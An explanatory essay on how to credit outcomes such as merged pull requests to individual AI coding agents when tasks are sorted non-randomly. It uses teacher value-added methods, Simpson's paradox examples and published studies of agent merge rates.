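# Attributing outcomes to individual AI agents when tasks are not randomly assigned

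## What it means to credit an outcome to one agent

An AI agent is a deployed configuration that does tasks. It consists of a language model, its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions), its tools, its instructions and its version. Companies give agents software bugs, customer tickets and research questions, and often score them by outcomes such as code merged, tickets closed or checks passed. An agent with a high merge rate may be good at its job, but it may also have received easy tasks or had careful people correct its work. Attribution means separating the agent's contribution from these other factors, which is hard mainly because companies don't assign tasks at random. Economists have worked on the same problem for teachers and schools for half a century, and much of what follows draws on their work.

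The definition of an agent is stricter here than in everyday usage, because the same product running on two different models counts as two agents. On GitHub, the code-hosting platform, users can run OpenAI Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 nano, or leave the choice to an automatic setting. A merge rate for "Codex" therefore combines the results of all these agents.

### How a task reaches an agent

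A workflow is the sequence of steps, by agents and people, that turns a task into an outcome. For example, a customer reports a bug, an agent reproduces it and drafts a fix, automated tests run, a second agent comments on the draft, and an engineer asks for changes and then merges or rejects the fix. The log records one outcome, but at least four parties contributed to it. Before the first agent starts work, someone or something also has to choose which agent gets the report.

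Often a user chooses which agent gets a task. In February, GitHub (2026) let more of its paying customers assign an issue to Claude, Codex or Copilot, or to several at once to compare their approaches. Users' beliefs about the agents influence that choice, so an engineer who thinks one agent is the strongest will probably give it the hardest bugs.

Other systems use a router, which is any rule or program that determines which agent receives a task. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) describes an "Auto" setting that considers which models are available and reliable, then rates the task on factors such as the reasoning it needs and how hard the bug is to diagnose. A router like this is designed to sort tasks by difficulty, but it may not succeed. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) lists "difficulty blindness" among the patterns prevalent across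 commercial routers, so an analyst cannot assume that the bigger model got the harder work.

Escalation is a more drastic kind of sorting, in which a cheap method tries first and passes on what it cannot handle. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used such a pipeline to label whether chatbot responses made unsupported claims. Fixed rules scored the clear responses, and a language model judged the ambiguous ones. Crayton then audited 550 responses, with difficult ones deliberately over-represented, using F1, an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. F1 was .762 on the 286 responses scored by the rules and .545 on the 264 scored by the language model. Crayton argues that this gap does not show the language model is much worse at the task than the rules, because the model got the harder cases.

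Finally, agents may choose their own tasks. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents how to run several copies of its coding agent together, says that a lead session can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next free task on the shared list. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes markets in agent labour where agents weigh costs and benefits before deciding whether to take part in a task. An agent that can decline tasks may have a high success rate because it avoids the hard ones, as a surgeon might by turning away the sickest patients.

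Sorting is the non-random matching of tasks, users or partners to agents. It is often sensible, but it distorts raw scores, sometimes enough to reverse how agents rank.

### A reversal, worked through

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 tasks.

| | A: tasks | A: solved | B: tasks | B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 90% | 200 | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 800 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 85% | 1,000 | 59% |

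Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. Agent A solves 810 of 900 easy tasks (90%) and 40 of 100 hard ones (40%). Agent B solves 190 of 200 easy tasks (95%) and 400 of 800 hard ones (50%). A leads by 26 points overall, 85% to 59%, even though B has a higher success rate on both easy and hard tasks. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because A attempted mostly easy tasks and B mostly hard ones. With an even mix and the same success rates on each type, A would solve 65% and B 72.5%.

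A's 26-point lead over B combines a 5.5-point disadvantage in performance on the same tasks with a 31.5-point advantage from getting easier tasks. B would have solved 90.5% of A's tasks, but it solved only 59% of its own because they were harder.

Suppose a manager trusts the dashboard and gives the hard work to A. If each agent can still take only 1,000 tasks, B gets 1,000 easy ones and A gets the remaining 100 easy and all 900 hard. Together they solve 1,400 tasks, down from 1,440 under the old routing. The best possible split, which gives all the hard tasks to B, yields 1,445, so the old routing was within five tasks of ideal even though it made B look weak.

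Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for language models in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a naive reading of the logs makes the larger model look worse. Real logs also lack the table's correct labels for "easy" and "hard". If B's hard tasks were harder than A's, comparing within rows would mislead as well, and any statistical adjustment for difficulty carries the same risk.

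### Contribution is a comparison

An agent's contribution is how much better or worse outcomes are because it, rather than a stated alternative, did the work. For task $i$, $Y_i(A)$ is the outcome if agent A does it, and $Y_i(B)$ is the outcome if agent B does. B's contribution relative to A is the average of $Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$ over a stated mix of tasks.

The definition leaves open the alternative and the mix of tasks, and the answer depends on both. B's contribution relative to A is 5.5 points on A's mix, 7.5 on an even mix and 9 on B's own mix, and all three figures are correct. The sign can also change with the mix. If B solved only 85% of easy tasks, A would be the better choice wherever fewer than a third of the tasks were hard, and B wherever more than a third were. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010), Dale Ballou made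 the equivalent point that no single number ranks two teachers if one does very well with struggling pupils and badly with advanced ones and the other does the reverse.

The harder problem is that half of the comparison is missing. If A fixes a bug and an engineer merges the fix, the log doesn't show whether B would have fixed it too, because B never worked on that bug. *A Potential Outcomes View of Value-Added Assessment in Education* (Rubin, Stuart and Zanutto, 2003) gives the example of a pupil who could attend school A or school B. Each school would lead to some test score at the end of fifth grade, but the pupil attends only one, so causal inference becomes a missing-data problem with at least half the data missing. With ten agents to choose from, nine tenths are missing. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) notes the same gap in router logs, which record only the outcome of the model that the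 past policy selected.

An agent's contribution to a single logged task remains unknown. Its average contribution over many tasks can be estimated if the tasks that went to B are comparable to those that went to A. Random assignment makes them comparable, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of tasks grows, but sorting tasks between the agents removes that guarantee.

Crediting an agent with everything it finishes assumes that nothing would have happened otherwise, but some tickets would have closed without any agent. Rubin and colleagues raise the same objection about schools, where a pupil's progress over a year is not the school's effect because children also learn and forget things without formal instruction.

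### Buying, routing and answering for results

The right alternative depends on who is asking. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, separated two questions that school rankings had treated as one. A parent wants to know how a child would do at this school compared with a typical one, and does not care whether the advantage comes from the staff, the other pupils or the neighbourhood. An official judging the staff needs to compare the school with one in identical circumstances whose practice is of average quality. A school in a poor district may do badly on the first comparison and very well on the second.

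Someone buying an agent is in the same position as the parent. The buyer wants to know how the total result, whether it comes from the model, the scaffold or the vendor's support desk, compares with the realistic alternatives, which are a rival product, the buyer's current engineers, or leaving the work undone. The comparison has to use the buyer's own mix of tasks. A company with mostly easy tickets gains about 5 points by choosing B over A, and a company with mostly hard ones gains nearly 10, which matters if B costs more.

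Each routing decision is about a particular task, so routing requires a separate comparison for each kind of task, and an overall average is of little use. B leads by 5 points on easy tasks and by 10 on hard ones, a difference that can't be seen in either of B's overall averages (59% and 72.5%). When B's capacity is short, it should therefore be given the hard tasks first.

Holding a party accountable, such as the agent's vendor under a performance contract or the team that maintains the agent, requires the official's comparison. This comparison should hold fixed whatever that party does not control: the difficulty of the tickets, the state of the code, the reviewers, and the other agents in the workflow. B's vendor should be judged against the 50% of B's tasks that A would have solved, not against A's 85%, so B's 59% is a good result. Raudenbush and Willms warn that this kind of effect is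 far harder to estimate than the parent's, because good circumstances and good practice tend to go together and most studies never measure practice. The same is likely to be true for agents. A well-run engineering team probably has both cleaner code and better-written agent instructions, and its success rate alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### The value-added idea

Economists call this kind of estimate "value-added". The term comes from the study of production, where it means the amount by which a product's value rises at each stage of manufacture (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015, *Value-Added Modeling*). Hanushek and Rivkin (2012), in *The Distribution of Teacher Quality and Implications for Policy*, trace value-added research in education back to the Coleman Report of 1966. Many readers took the report to mean that schools hardly matter compared with families and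 peers, though Hanushek and Rivkin consider it deeply flawed. Hanushek (1971), in *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement*, asked "do teachers count?" using data on third graders in one school district, and Richard Murnane published another early study in 1975.

Decades of such work found that the items on a teacher's CV, such as a graduate degree or experience beyond the first year or two, predict little about how much pupils learn. Researchers therefore began estimating each teacher's effect directly from pupils' results, after adjusting for how the pupils differed to begin with. The differences between teachers were large. According to Hanushek and Rivkin's summary, having a mathematics teacher at the 75th percentile of effectiveness instead of the 25th would move an average pupil to about the 58th percentile in one year. US states began using the method in their evaluations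 in the 1990s. It was later used in personnel decisions, and newspapers published the scores of named teachers. Similar research on hospitals, known as "case-mix adjustment", compares them after adjusting for how ill their patients are.

Rothstein (2009), in *Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*, states what any such measure has to achieve: it must reflect teachers' causal effects and leave out differences among pupils that existed beforehand. The usual starting point is an equation, here adapted from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, who thought their methods could help to check staff evaluations in other professions too. With tasks in place of pupils and agents in place of teachers, it reads

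$$Y_i = \beta X_i + \mu_j + \theta_c + \varepsilon_i$$

or, in words, outcome = task characteristics + agent's contribution + shared shocks + task noise.

$Y_i$ is the outcome of task $i$, for instance 1 if the engineer merges the fix and 0 if not. $X_i$ is what an analyst can observe about the task before any agent starts on it, such as a difficulty rating, the programming language or the size of the codebase. $\beta$ converts those features into an expected outcome.

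The quantity to estimate is $\mu_j$, the contribution of agent $j$. Chetty and colleagues set the average teacher's value to zero. Doing the same for agents makes the average agent the alternative to which agent $j$ is compared. A $\mu_j$ of 0.05 then means five more successes per hundred tasks than the average agent would have had with the same work.

Shared shocks, $\theta_c$, affect a whole batch of tasks. In a school, the batch is a class. For agents, it might be the tasks from a week when the test servers kept failing, or from a month under an unusually strict reviewer. Shared shocks get their own term because they don't average out within a batch as individual luck does. An average over 400 tasks from one bad week still includes the full effect of that week. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_i$, is noise specific to a single task, including the randomness in a model's output.

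An agent's raw score is the average of the whole right-hand side of the equation. The other terms may be related to $\mu_j$, and Chetty and colleagues call accounting for that selection the key challenge. Subtracting an estimate of $\beta X_i$ removes the difficulty that the analyst can see. If an agent also got more than its share of unrecorded difficulty, its score still contains the resulting error, which is called sorting bias.

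The equation also gives each agent one number, which is a simplification even for A and B, since B's lead is 5 points on one kind of task and 10 on the other. Raudenbush and Willms allow a school's effect to vary from pupil to pupil for this reason. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that when agents work together, one number per agent cannot account for their interaction, so an agent's contribution has to depend on which other agents are present.

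### How far the analogy with teachers goes

Crediting outcomes to one AI agent raises the same central problem as crediting pupils' results to one teacher, because neither tasks nor pupils are assigned at random. Koedel and colleagues cite several studies showing that assignment to teachers is not random even within a single school. Principals and parents shape those assignments, much as routers and users determine which agent gets a task. Colleagues can also affect the outcome. The National Research Council warns that a teacher's score may include the effects of school leaders' or fellow teachers' work, and a patient code reviewer can similarly raise an agent's merge rate.

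Value-added models rely heavily on the pupil's test score from the year before, which summarizes much of the pupil's history in one number. A new bug report has no such score, so somebody has to construct a measure of its difficulty before anyone assigns it. This is probably the most troublesome difference between the two fields.

In other respects agents are easier to study than teachers. A primary-school teacher typically has one class a year, while a company can run a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, so data can accumulate quickly. Copying also makes a good estimate more useful, because a company can give every task to its best agent if the price is acceptable, whereas a school district can't put its best teacher in front of every child. But some problems affect all the copies at once, such as an outage at the model's provider.

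Engineers can also often restore a software task to its original state and give it to B, whereas no child can repeat third grade from the same starting point with a different teacher. B's result only approximates the missing outcome, partly because the reviewers and users do not reset with the code and partly because agents do not repeat themselves exactly. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 4,116 pairs of model and question twice with nothing changed, and 5.37% of them received different scores. "What B would have done" is therefore a range of possible results, each with some probability.

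Despite these advantages, an agent can change more abruptly than a teacher, even overnight. When GitHub (2026) brought its automatic setting to the command line in April, it told users that the models behind the setting would change over time. A routine update can also change which agent a user gets. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now gives priority to the model that a user's prompt names for a teammate, but before version 2.1.251 an environment variable took precedence, so the same request under the same settings could produce a different agent after the update. Rubin and colleagues list among the standard assumptions of causal inference that a treatment comes in only one version. For agents, that assumption can hold only if the log records the model, the scaffold version and the settings for every task.

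## What records of deployed agents show

Much of the public evidence about deployed agents comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone with permission either merges or closes. Public projects on GitHub record who opened each pull request and whether it was merged, so anyone can calculate how often people merge a given agent's work.

Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* with 456,535 pull requests. The version in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository holds one project's code) and ends on August 1, 2025. Most analyses use a curated part of it, 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). OpenAI Codex opened 21,799 of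 these, GitHub Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459.

Li and colleagues found the pull requests through traces the products leave, such as a branch name starting with "codex/", Devin's own account, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. These traces identify only the product, so each of the five names covers many agents, and vendors have since replaced the agents of 2025. The numbers are still good evidence about what a merge rate measures, but not about which product is best today.

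### Raw rates and task types

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the five products on 7,156 of the curated pull requests. Raw acceptance rates were 61.6% for Devin, 68.0% for Copilot, 71.9% for Claude Code, 74.5% for Cursor and 77.9% for Codex.

The products did different work, though. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, and new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Some of this difference comes from how people assign tasks. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), project maintainers assign Copilot an issue from GitHub's tracker, while Devin takes work through Slack or a web page. The type of task also matters to the outcome. Pinna and colleagues found that people accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, but 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements.

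They therefore compared the products within each type of task. Ten pairs of products and nine task types made 90 possible comparisons, of which 64 had enough data. That many tests would produce a few false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, so they divided the threshold by 64. Six differences were still statistically significant, five on bug fixes and one on features. In the largest, people accepted 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's.

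The agents may still differ in the other 58 comparisons. Claude Code had 139 pull requests across all the task types, too few for anything but a very large difference to pass such a strict threshold. The six differences that did pass are also less certain than they look, because the tests treat every pull request as independent, but those sent to one repository face the same people and rules. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the significance of their results.

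Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, published merge rates and counts by product and task type for nearly the whole curated set. Weighted by those counts, the overall merge rates are 83% for Codex and 43% for Copilot. The mix of task types seems to explain little of this gap. If Codex had kept its own rate on each type of task but had Copilot's mix of types, its overall rate would still have been 83%, and the same is true with Devin's mix.

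Task type affects whether people merge a change, but it explains almost none of the 40-point gap between Codex and Copilot. Codex may have done better work on every type of task, it may have received easier tasks within each type, or both. For example, the label "bug fix" covers both a wrong default in a settings file and a crash that happens once a week on one customer's machine. An agent that mostly gets the second kind of bug will look bad at fixing bugs.

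### Filtering on review

Pinna and colleagues studied 7,156 pull requests, about a fifth of the curated set. They kept only closed pull requests from permissively licensed repositories, and only those with at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator, to be sure that somebody had evaluated the work.

In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the curated set were merged within six minutes of being opened. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with some discussion took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Probably nobody read much code before most of the six-minute merges.

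Reviewers discuss a change after the task has been assigned, and whether they discuss it depends partly on what the agent produced. Suppose agents A and B each submit 100 similar changes. Of A's changes, 80 are clean enough to merge without discussion, and reviewers discuss the other 20 and merge half of them. Of B's changes, 40 are clean enough to merge without discussion, and reviewers discuss the other 60 and again merge half. In total, 90 of A's changes and 70 of B's are merged. An analyst who keeps only the discussed changes finds a 50% merge rate for both agents and concludes that they are equally good.

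The filter kept 47% of Devin's curated pull requests and 44% of Copilot's, but only 9% of Codex's. The rules on closure and licences may account for some of this difference, but the review rule probably accounts for most of it, because Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests.

The rule may also have been stricter for some products than for others. Russo explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. If "creator" means the account that opened the pull request, a developer who launches an agent and then comments on its work counts as someone other than the creator when the agent is Devin, but not when it is Codex.

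Dropping the filter doesn't solve the problem, because the score would then be based largely on changes that nobody seems to have examined. A better filter would use something settled before the agent started, such as whether the repository already required a second person to approve every change. The same problem arises in customer support. If a company scores its support agents only on chats that customers rated, it is filtering on something the agents influenced, since a customer who gets a quick answer may leave without rating the chat.

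### How the order changes

The ranking of the products changes with several choices, including how pull requests are filtered. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) used repositories with at least 500 stars and dropped pull requests without human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used only Python repositories, followed them until November 2025, and adjusted for the repository. The table shows merge rates in per cent. The first column has Rahman and colleagues' rates weighted by task counts, the second is from Pinna and colleagues, the third is from Peralta and colleagues, and the last two are from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues.

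| | All submitted | Closed, outside review or comment | Closed, human-reviewed | Closed, Python | Python, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83 | 78 | 71 | 91 | 74 |
| Cursor | 65 | 75 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| Claude Code | 59 | 72 | 61 | 79 | 84 |
| Copilot | 43 | 68 | 59 | 70 | 60 |
| Devin | 54 | 62 | 54 | 38 | 43 |

Codex leads by 18 points in the first column, is level with Cursor in the third, and trails Claude Code by 10 points in the last. Claude Code ranges from 59% to 84%. In other samples, Li and colleagues reported 52.5% of 101 pull requests for Claude Code in the first AIDev release, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 83.8% of 567.

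Some of the changes in the agents' ranking come from how open pull requests are counted. In the first AIDev release, people had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32.1%, leaving about 30% open. They had merged 48.9% of Devin's and rejected 48.4%, leaving almost none open. Devin's merge rate is therefore 11 points higher than Copilot's if every pull request counts, but 4 points lower if only closed ones do. The ranking also depends on the period compared. Pinna and colleagues had 32 weeks of data on Devin, whose merge rate rose over that time, and 11 weeks on Copilot. In the 11 weeks that all five products shared, Devin and Copilot tied at 68.0%.

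Comparisons between agents and people depend just as much on which pull requests are counted. In the first release, human pull requests had a merge rate of 76.8%, at least 11 points above every product. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, counted only closed pull requests in the later curated set and found merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. The later set has a larger share of Codex, the product with the highest rate, and counting only closed pull requests leaves out those still awaiting a decision, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that agents improved.

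A rejection isn't always evidence that the agent failed. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear signs of agent failure, such as broken tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or because someone was only trying out the tool. The remaining 33.1% left no evidence either way.

Clear failures by the agent made up 24% of the reviewed rejections for Devin and 48% for Codex. Given each product's rejection rate in the full sample, roughly 11% of Devin's pull requests and roughly 14% of Codex's were rejected because of a visible fault of the agent. Codex's 17-point lead in merge rate disappears when only these failures are counted. The samples are too small to show which product has the higher failure rate, and the unexplained rejections could change the result in either direction.

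Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' adjustment matters most, because it reverses the top two. They fitted a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds that people merge a pull request:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{merged}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{product}} + \beta_{\text{quarter}} + u_j$$

$i$ is the pull request and $j$ the repository. The quarter records how far the repository was into its own period of using agents, and $u_j$ is the repository's baseline, which is high for repositories that merge nearly everything and low for strict ones. The adjusted rates are predictions for a repository with an average baseline. Codex's rate falls from 91% to 74% after adjustment, probably because much of its work went to repositories that merge almost everything.

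Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Code performs strongly even in larger and more complex projects, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over Codex is not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and is based on 191 pull requests in 22 repositories. The model also doesn't account for the type of task. More importantly, it assumes that a repository's baseline is unrelated to which product its developers use. Where a repository has pull requests from only one product, the data can't directly separate the product's effect from the repository's baseline, so the model relies on that assumption. If Claude Code was used more in lenient projects, its estimated effect would include some of that leniency.

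### How much depends on the repository

Russo's study measures how large these differences between repositories are. Its main outcome is resolution time, the hours from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. The model is multilevel, which means that it separates variation between repositories from variation among pull requests within one repository:

$$\log(1 + \text{hours}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta x_{ij} + \gamma z_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

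The $x_{ij}$ are features of the pull request, including its size, its task type and the product that wrote it. The $z_j$ are features of the repository, such as popularity, programming language and age. The remaining terms are $u_j$, how far the repository departs from what those features predict, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, how far one pull request departs from its repository's typical value. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of $u_j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the repository's share is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$.

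That share was 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52) across 392 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests each. It was 0.50 without adjusting for any of the features, so everything Russo could observe about the changes, products and projects explained only part of it. Excluding one unusual repository lowers the estimate from 0.39 to 0.31.

A share of 0.39 means that the resolution times of two pull requests in the same repository have a correlation of 0.39 after adjustment. By the standard formula for clustered data, 100 pull requests from one repository therefore give about as much information on an agent's average resolution time across repositories as two or three pull requests from separate ones.

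Repositories also differ in how they handle human pull requests, so Russo compared agent and human pull requests in 280 repositories that had enough of both. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agent pull requests and 0.62 for human ones, a ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long.

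The size of this ratio depends on how late outcomes are counted. The agent records stop in July 2025, but Russo collected the human outcomes in June 2026, so human pull requests had almost a year longer to be resolved. The ratio is 1.76 if human pull requests resolved after the agent records stop are counted as still open, as they would have been in the agent data, and 1.39 if their later outcomes are included. The ratio stays above 1 on every logarithmic or rank-based scale Russo tried, though a placebo check on the size of pull requests suggests that part of the difference exists before review begins.

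The contrast is larger for rejection. The variance ratio is 2.39 (1.71 to 3.47), and the repository's share of the variance is 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people. A repository one standard deviation stricter than average multiplies the odds of rejection by about 3 for an agent's pull request and by about 2 for a person's. If an average repository rejects 25% of agent pull requests, one that is a standard deviation stricter would reject 50%, and one that is a standard deviation more lenient would reject 10%. The resulting merge rates, 50% and 90%, are much further apart than those of the best and worst products in Pinna and colleagues' comparison.

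The repositories' own habits may not explain all of that spread. The comparison with human work did not account for which product wrote each change, because people's pull requests have no such label, so a repository that used a weak agent would look strict. However, a separate model of agent pull requests alone did include the product, and its estimate of the repository's share for rejection was similar, at 0.26.

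Performance fixes, changes meant to make software run faster, show the same pattern. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 of them from a later release of AIDev. Repositories that had previously merged a larger share of their other agent pull requests merged these fixes more often, with the merge rate rising from 33% to 84%. Qi and colleagues also coded what each fix did, how its author described it and whether it came with tests, and detected no similar difference between merged and rejected fixes on any of these. Merged fixes did delete a larger share of the lines they changed, the only difference in the fixes themselves that held up within products and within repositories.

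None of this proves that repositories cause the outcomes. A project may merge nearly every pull request because its maintainers are lenient, give agents easy work, or have learned to write good instructions. Pooled records can't separate these explanations from a difference between agents, because 285 of Russo's 392 repositories received pull requests from only one of the five products, which leaves no other product to compare within the same repository.

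### The person who launches the agent

The developer who starts the agent, and who often also accepts its work, may explain the differences between repositories. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Agents hardly ever make the decision to merge. In *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), only 54 merged pull requests (0.24%) had an approver classed as an agent, and a person had already finished reviewing 33 of those.

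In Yoshioka and colleagues' model, having the same person submit and merge an agent's pull request multiplied its odds of success by 5,419. That number is too large to take at face value, and the variable probably restates the outcome in part, because an open pull request has no one who merged it. The variable also depends on the product. Codex's pull requests are submitted from the developer's own account and Devin's from a bot's, so a developer who merges the agent's work counts as the submitter with Codex but not with Devin.

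Russo tested the launcher's role more directly, using the relationship to the repository that GitHub displays for each account. Owners and members of the project launched 43.8% of agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of human ones. Adding this role to the model reduced the variance in rejection between repositories by about 10%. For resolution time, it did not reduce the variance, and the gap between agents and people stayed the same.

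This is weak evidence that launchers don't matter, because the measure is crude. Russo could not identify the launcher for one in five agent pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's. GitHub's labels also don't reliably show who can merge. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that even authors labelled as outsiders mostly merged their own pull requests, and attributes the mislabelling to private memberships and permissions that the public data don't show. A developer's formal role also doesn't measure how well they write instructions or how closely they read the result.

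The most promising comparison in these records is between two agents that the same developer launched in the same repository, because the project's rules and the developer's habits would be the same for both. Russo's data include 107 repositories with more than one product, so some of these pairs may exist. But the developer still decided which agent got which task, and the records don't show whether the agent the developer trusted more got the harder bugs.

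## Adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks

If analysts knew how hard each bug was, they could compare two agents fairly even when developers gave the hardest bugs to the agent they trusted more. Value-added models are meant to approximate this comparison using whatever the records contain about each task.

### From raw rates to adjusted scores

Chetty and colleagues start with a regression that has a separate intercept for each teacher. With agents in place of teachers, it is

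$$Y_i = \alpha_j + \beta X_i + e_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome of task $i$, $X_i$ describes the task, and $\alpha_j$ is the intercept of agent $j$, which did the task. The intercept absorbs the agent's average performance, so the estimate of $\beta$ comes from comparing each agent's harder tasks with the same agent's easier ones. The next step is to subtract $\hat\beta X_i$, the estimated effect of the task's characteristics, from each outcome. The average of what remains, over all of an agent's tasks, is the agent's adjusted score.

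In the earlier example, agent A's success rate is 50 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones (40% against 90%), and agent B's is 45 points lower (50% against 95%). The regression combines these differences into one estimate of 46.8 points, which is closer to B's figure because B's tasks were more evenly mixed (20% easy, against 90% for A). Adding back 46.8 points for every hard task raises A's score from 85% to 89.7% and B's from 59% to 96.4%, so B leads by 6.8 points after the adjustment, having trailed by 26 before it.

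Suppose the analyst leaves out the intercepts and compares all the hard tasks with all the easy ones. The two agents together solved 90.9% of easy tasks and 48.9% of hard ones, a gap of 42 points. This gap is too small because B, the better agent, did most of the hard tasks and raised the success rate on them. Adjusting by this gap gives B a lead of 3.4 points, less than its true lead on either kind of task. If the better agent had done mostly easy tasks, the gap would have been too large, and the adjusted scores would again have been too close together.

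This mistake had little effect on teachers' scores. When Chetty and colleagues left out the intercepts, the new scores correlated at 0.98 with the old ones, because pupils differ much more within classrooms than between them. A router that sends most hard tasks to one agent separates tasks by difficulty far more than schools separate pupils by classroom.

The intercepts also limit which characteristics an analyst can adjust for. For example, the regression can estimate repository effects only from agents that have worked in more than one repository. Without intercepts, it would attribute every difference in outcomes between repositories to the repositories themselves, as if the agents in each were equally good on average.

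### What forecast bias measures

Chetty and colleagues judge scores by what would happen in an experiment. Suppose past logs predict that one agent will solve 10 more tasks per hundred than another, and someone then assigns new tasks at random. If the lead turns out to be 8 tasks per hundred, 80% of the predicted difference was real. Across all agents, this share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(\mu_j, \hat\mu_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\mu_j)}$$

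where $\mu_j$ is an agent's true contribution and $\hat\mu_j$ is its score. Forecast bias is $1-\lambda$, or 20% in this example.

A set of scores can have no forecast bias even if every score is wrong. An example with four agents illustrates this, with each agent's contribution given in points relative to the average agent.

| Agent | Score | True contribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | +2 | +2 |
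| Q | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| R | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| S | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The top two agents, P and Q, have scores 8 points above the bottom two, R and S, and on average they really are 8 points better. A company that replaced R and S with P and Q would gain what the scores predicted. But P and Q have the same score even though Q is 4 points better than P, so the scores are unfair to Q's vendor.

If $b_j$ is the error in agent $j$'s score, forecast bias is zero only when $\text{Cov}(\mu_j, b_j) = -\text{Var}(b_j)$. This means overrated agents must be weaker, on average, by exactly as much as they are overrated. Chetty and colleagues consider such an exact relationship unlikely, and conclude that if a model chosen in advance has no forecast bias, it is unlikely to be biased for individual teachers either. The model has to be chosen in advance because anyone can remove forecast bias afterwards by multiplying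 all the scores by $\lambda$, without correcting the errors in agents' scores relative to one another.

### Why last year's test scores worked

Chetty and colleagues estimated forecast bias for several sets of controls, using a natural experiment in which teachers joined and left schools in a large US district.

| What the model adjusted for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Year and grade only | 66% |
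| Everything in the full model except prior test scores | 45.4% |
| The pupil's prior score in the same subject | 10.2% |
| The pupil's prior scores in maths and English | 4.8% |
| Prior scores of the pupil, the class and the school grade | 3.8% |
| Full model | 2.6% |

Adjusting for many other facts about pupils, including their past absences and whether they received special education, still left a forecast bias of 45%. Adjusting for two test scores from the year before reduced it to about 5%. The differences among the last three rows are too small to support firm conclusions, since the 95% interval for the full model reaches 9.1%.

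Chetty and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that large schools assign pupils to classes mainly by last year's test performance and factors correlated with it. If so, the most useful control is the information available to the person or program making the assignment. For example, if a router chose agents using only a difficulty rating and chance, adjusting for that rating would remove the sorting bias, even if the rating measured difficulty poorly.

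Staiger, Kane and Johnson (2025), in *Why Does Value-Added Work?*, explain this more fully with a model in which pupils' knowledge builds up from year to year and each test measures it imperfectly. Using eleven years of data from North Carolina, they found little evidence that some pupils consistently grow faster than others. A pupil's knowledge at the start of the year therefore captures most of the difference between pupils that an analyst has to adjust for.

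This adjustment can be wrong because test scores partly reflect luck. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in prior scores among a teacher's pupils, the estimated effect of prior scores will be a fifth too small, an error called attenuation. Suppose a school groups pupils by what their previous teachers thought they knew, and one teacher's pupils start with a true lead of 10 points. The model subtracts only 8 points, and the teacher gets credit for the other 2. If the school had grouped pupils by test score, the adjustment would have been correct, because part of the 10-point lead would have been luck that did not carry over.

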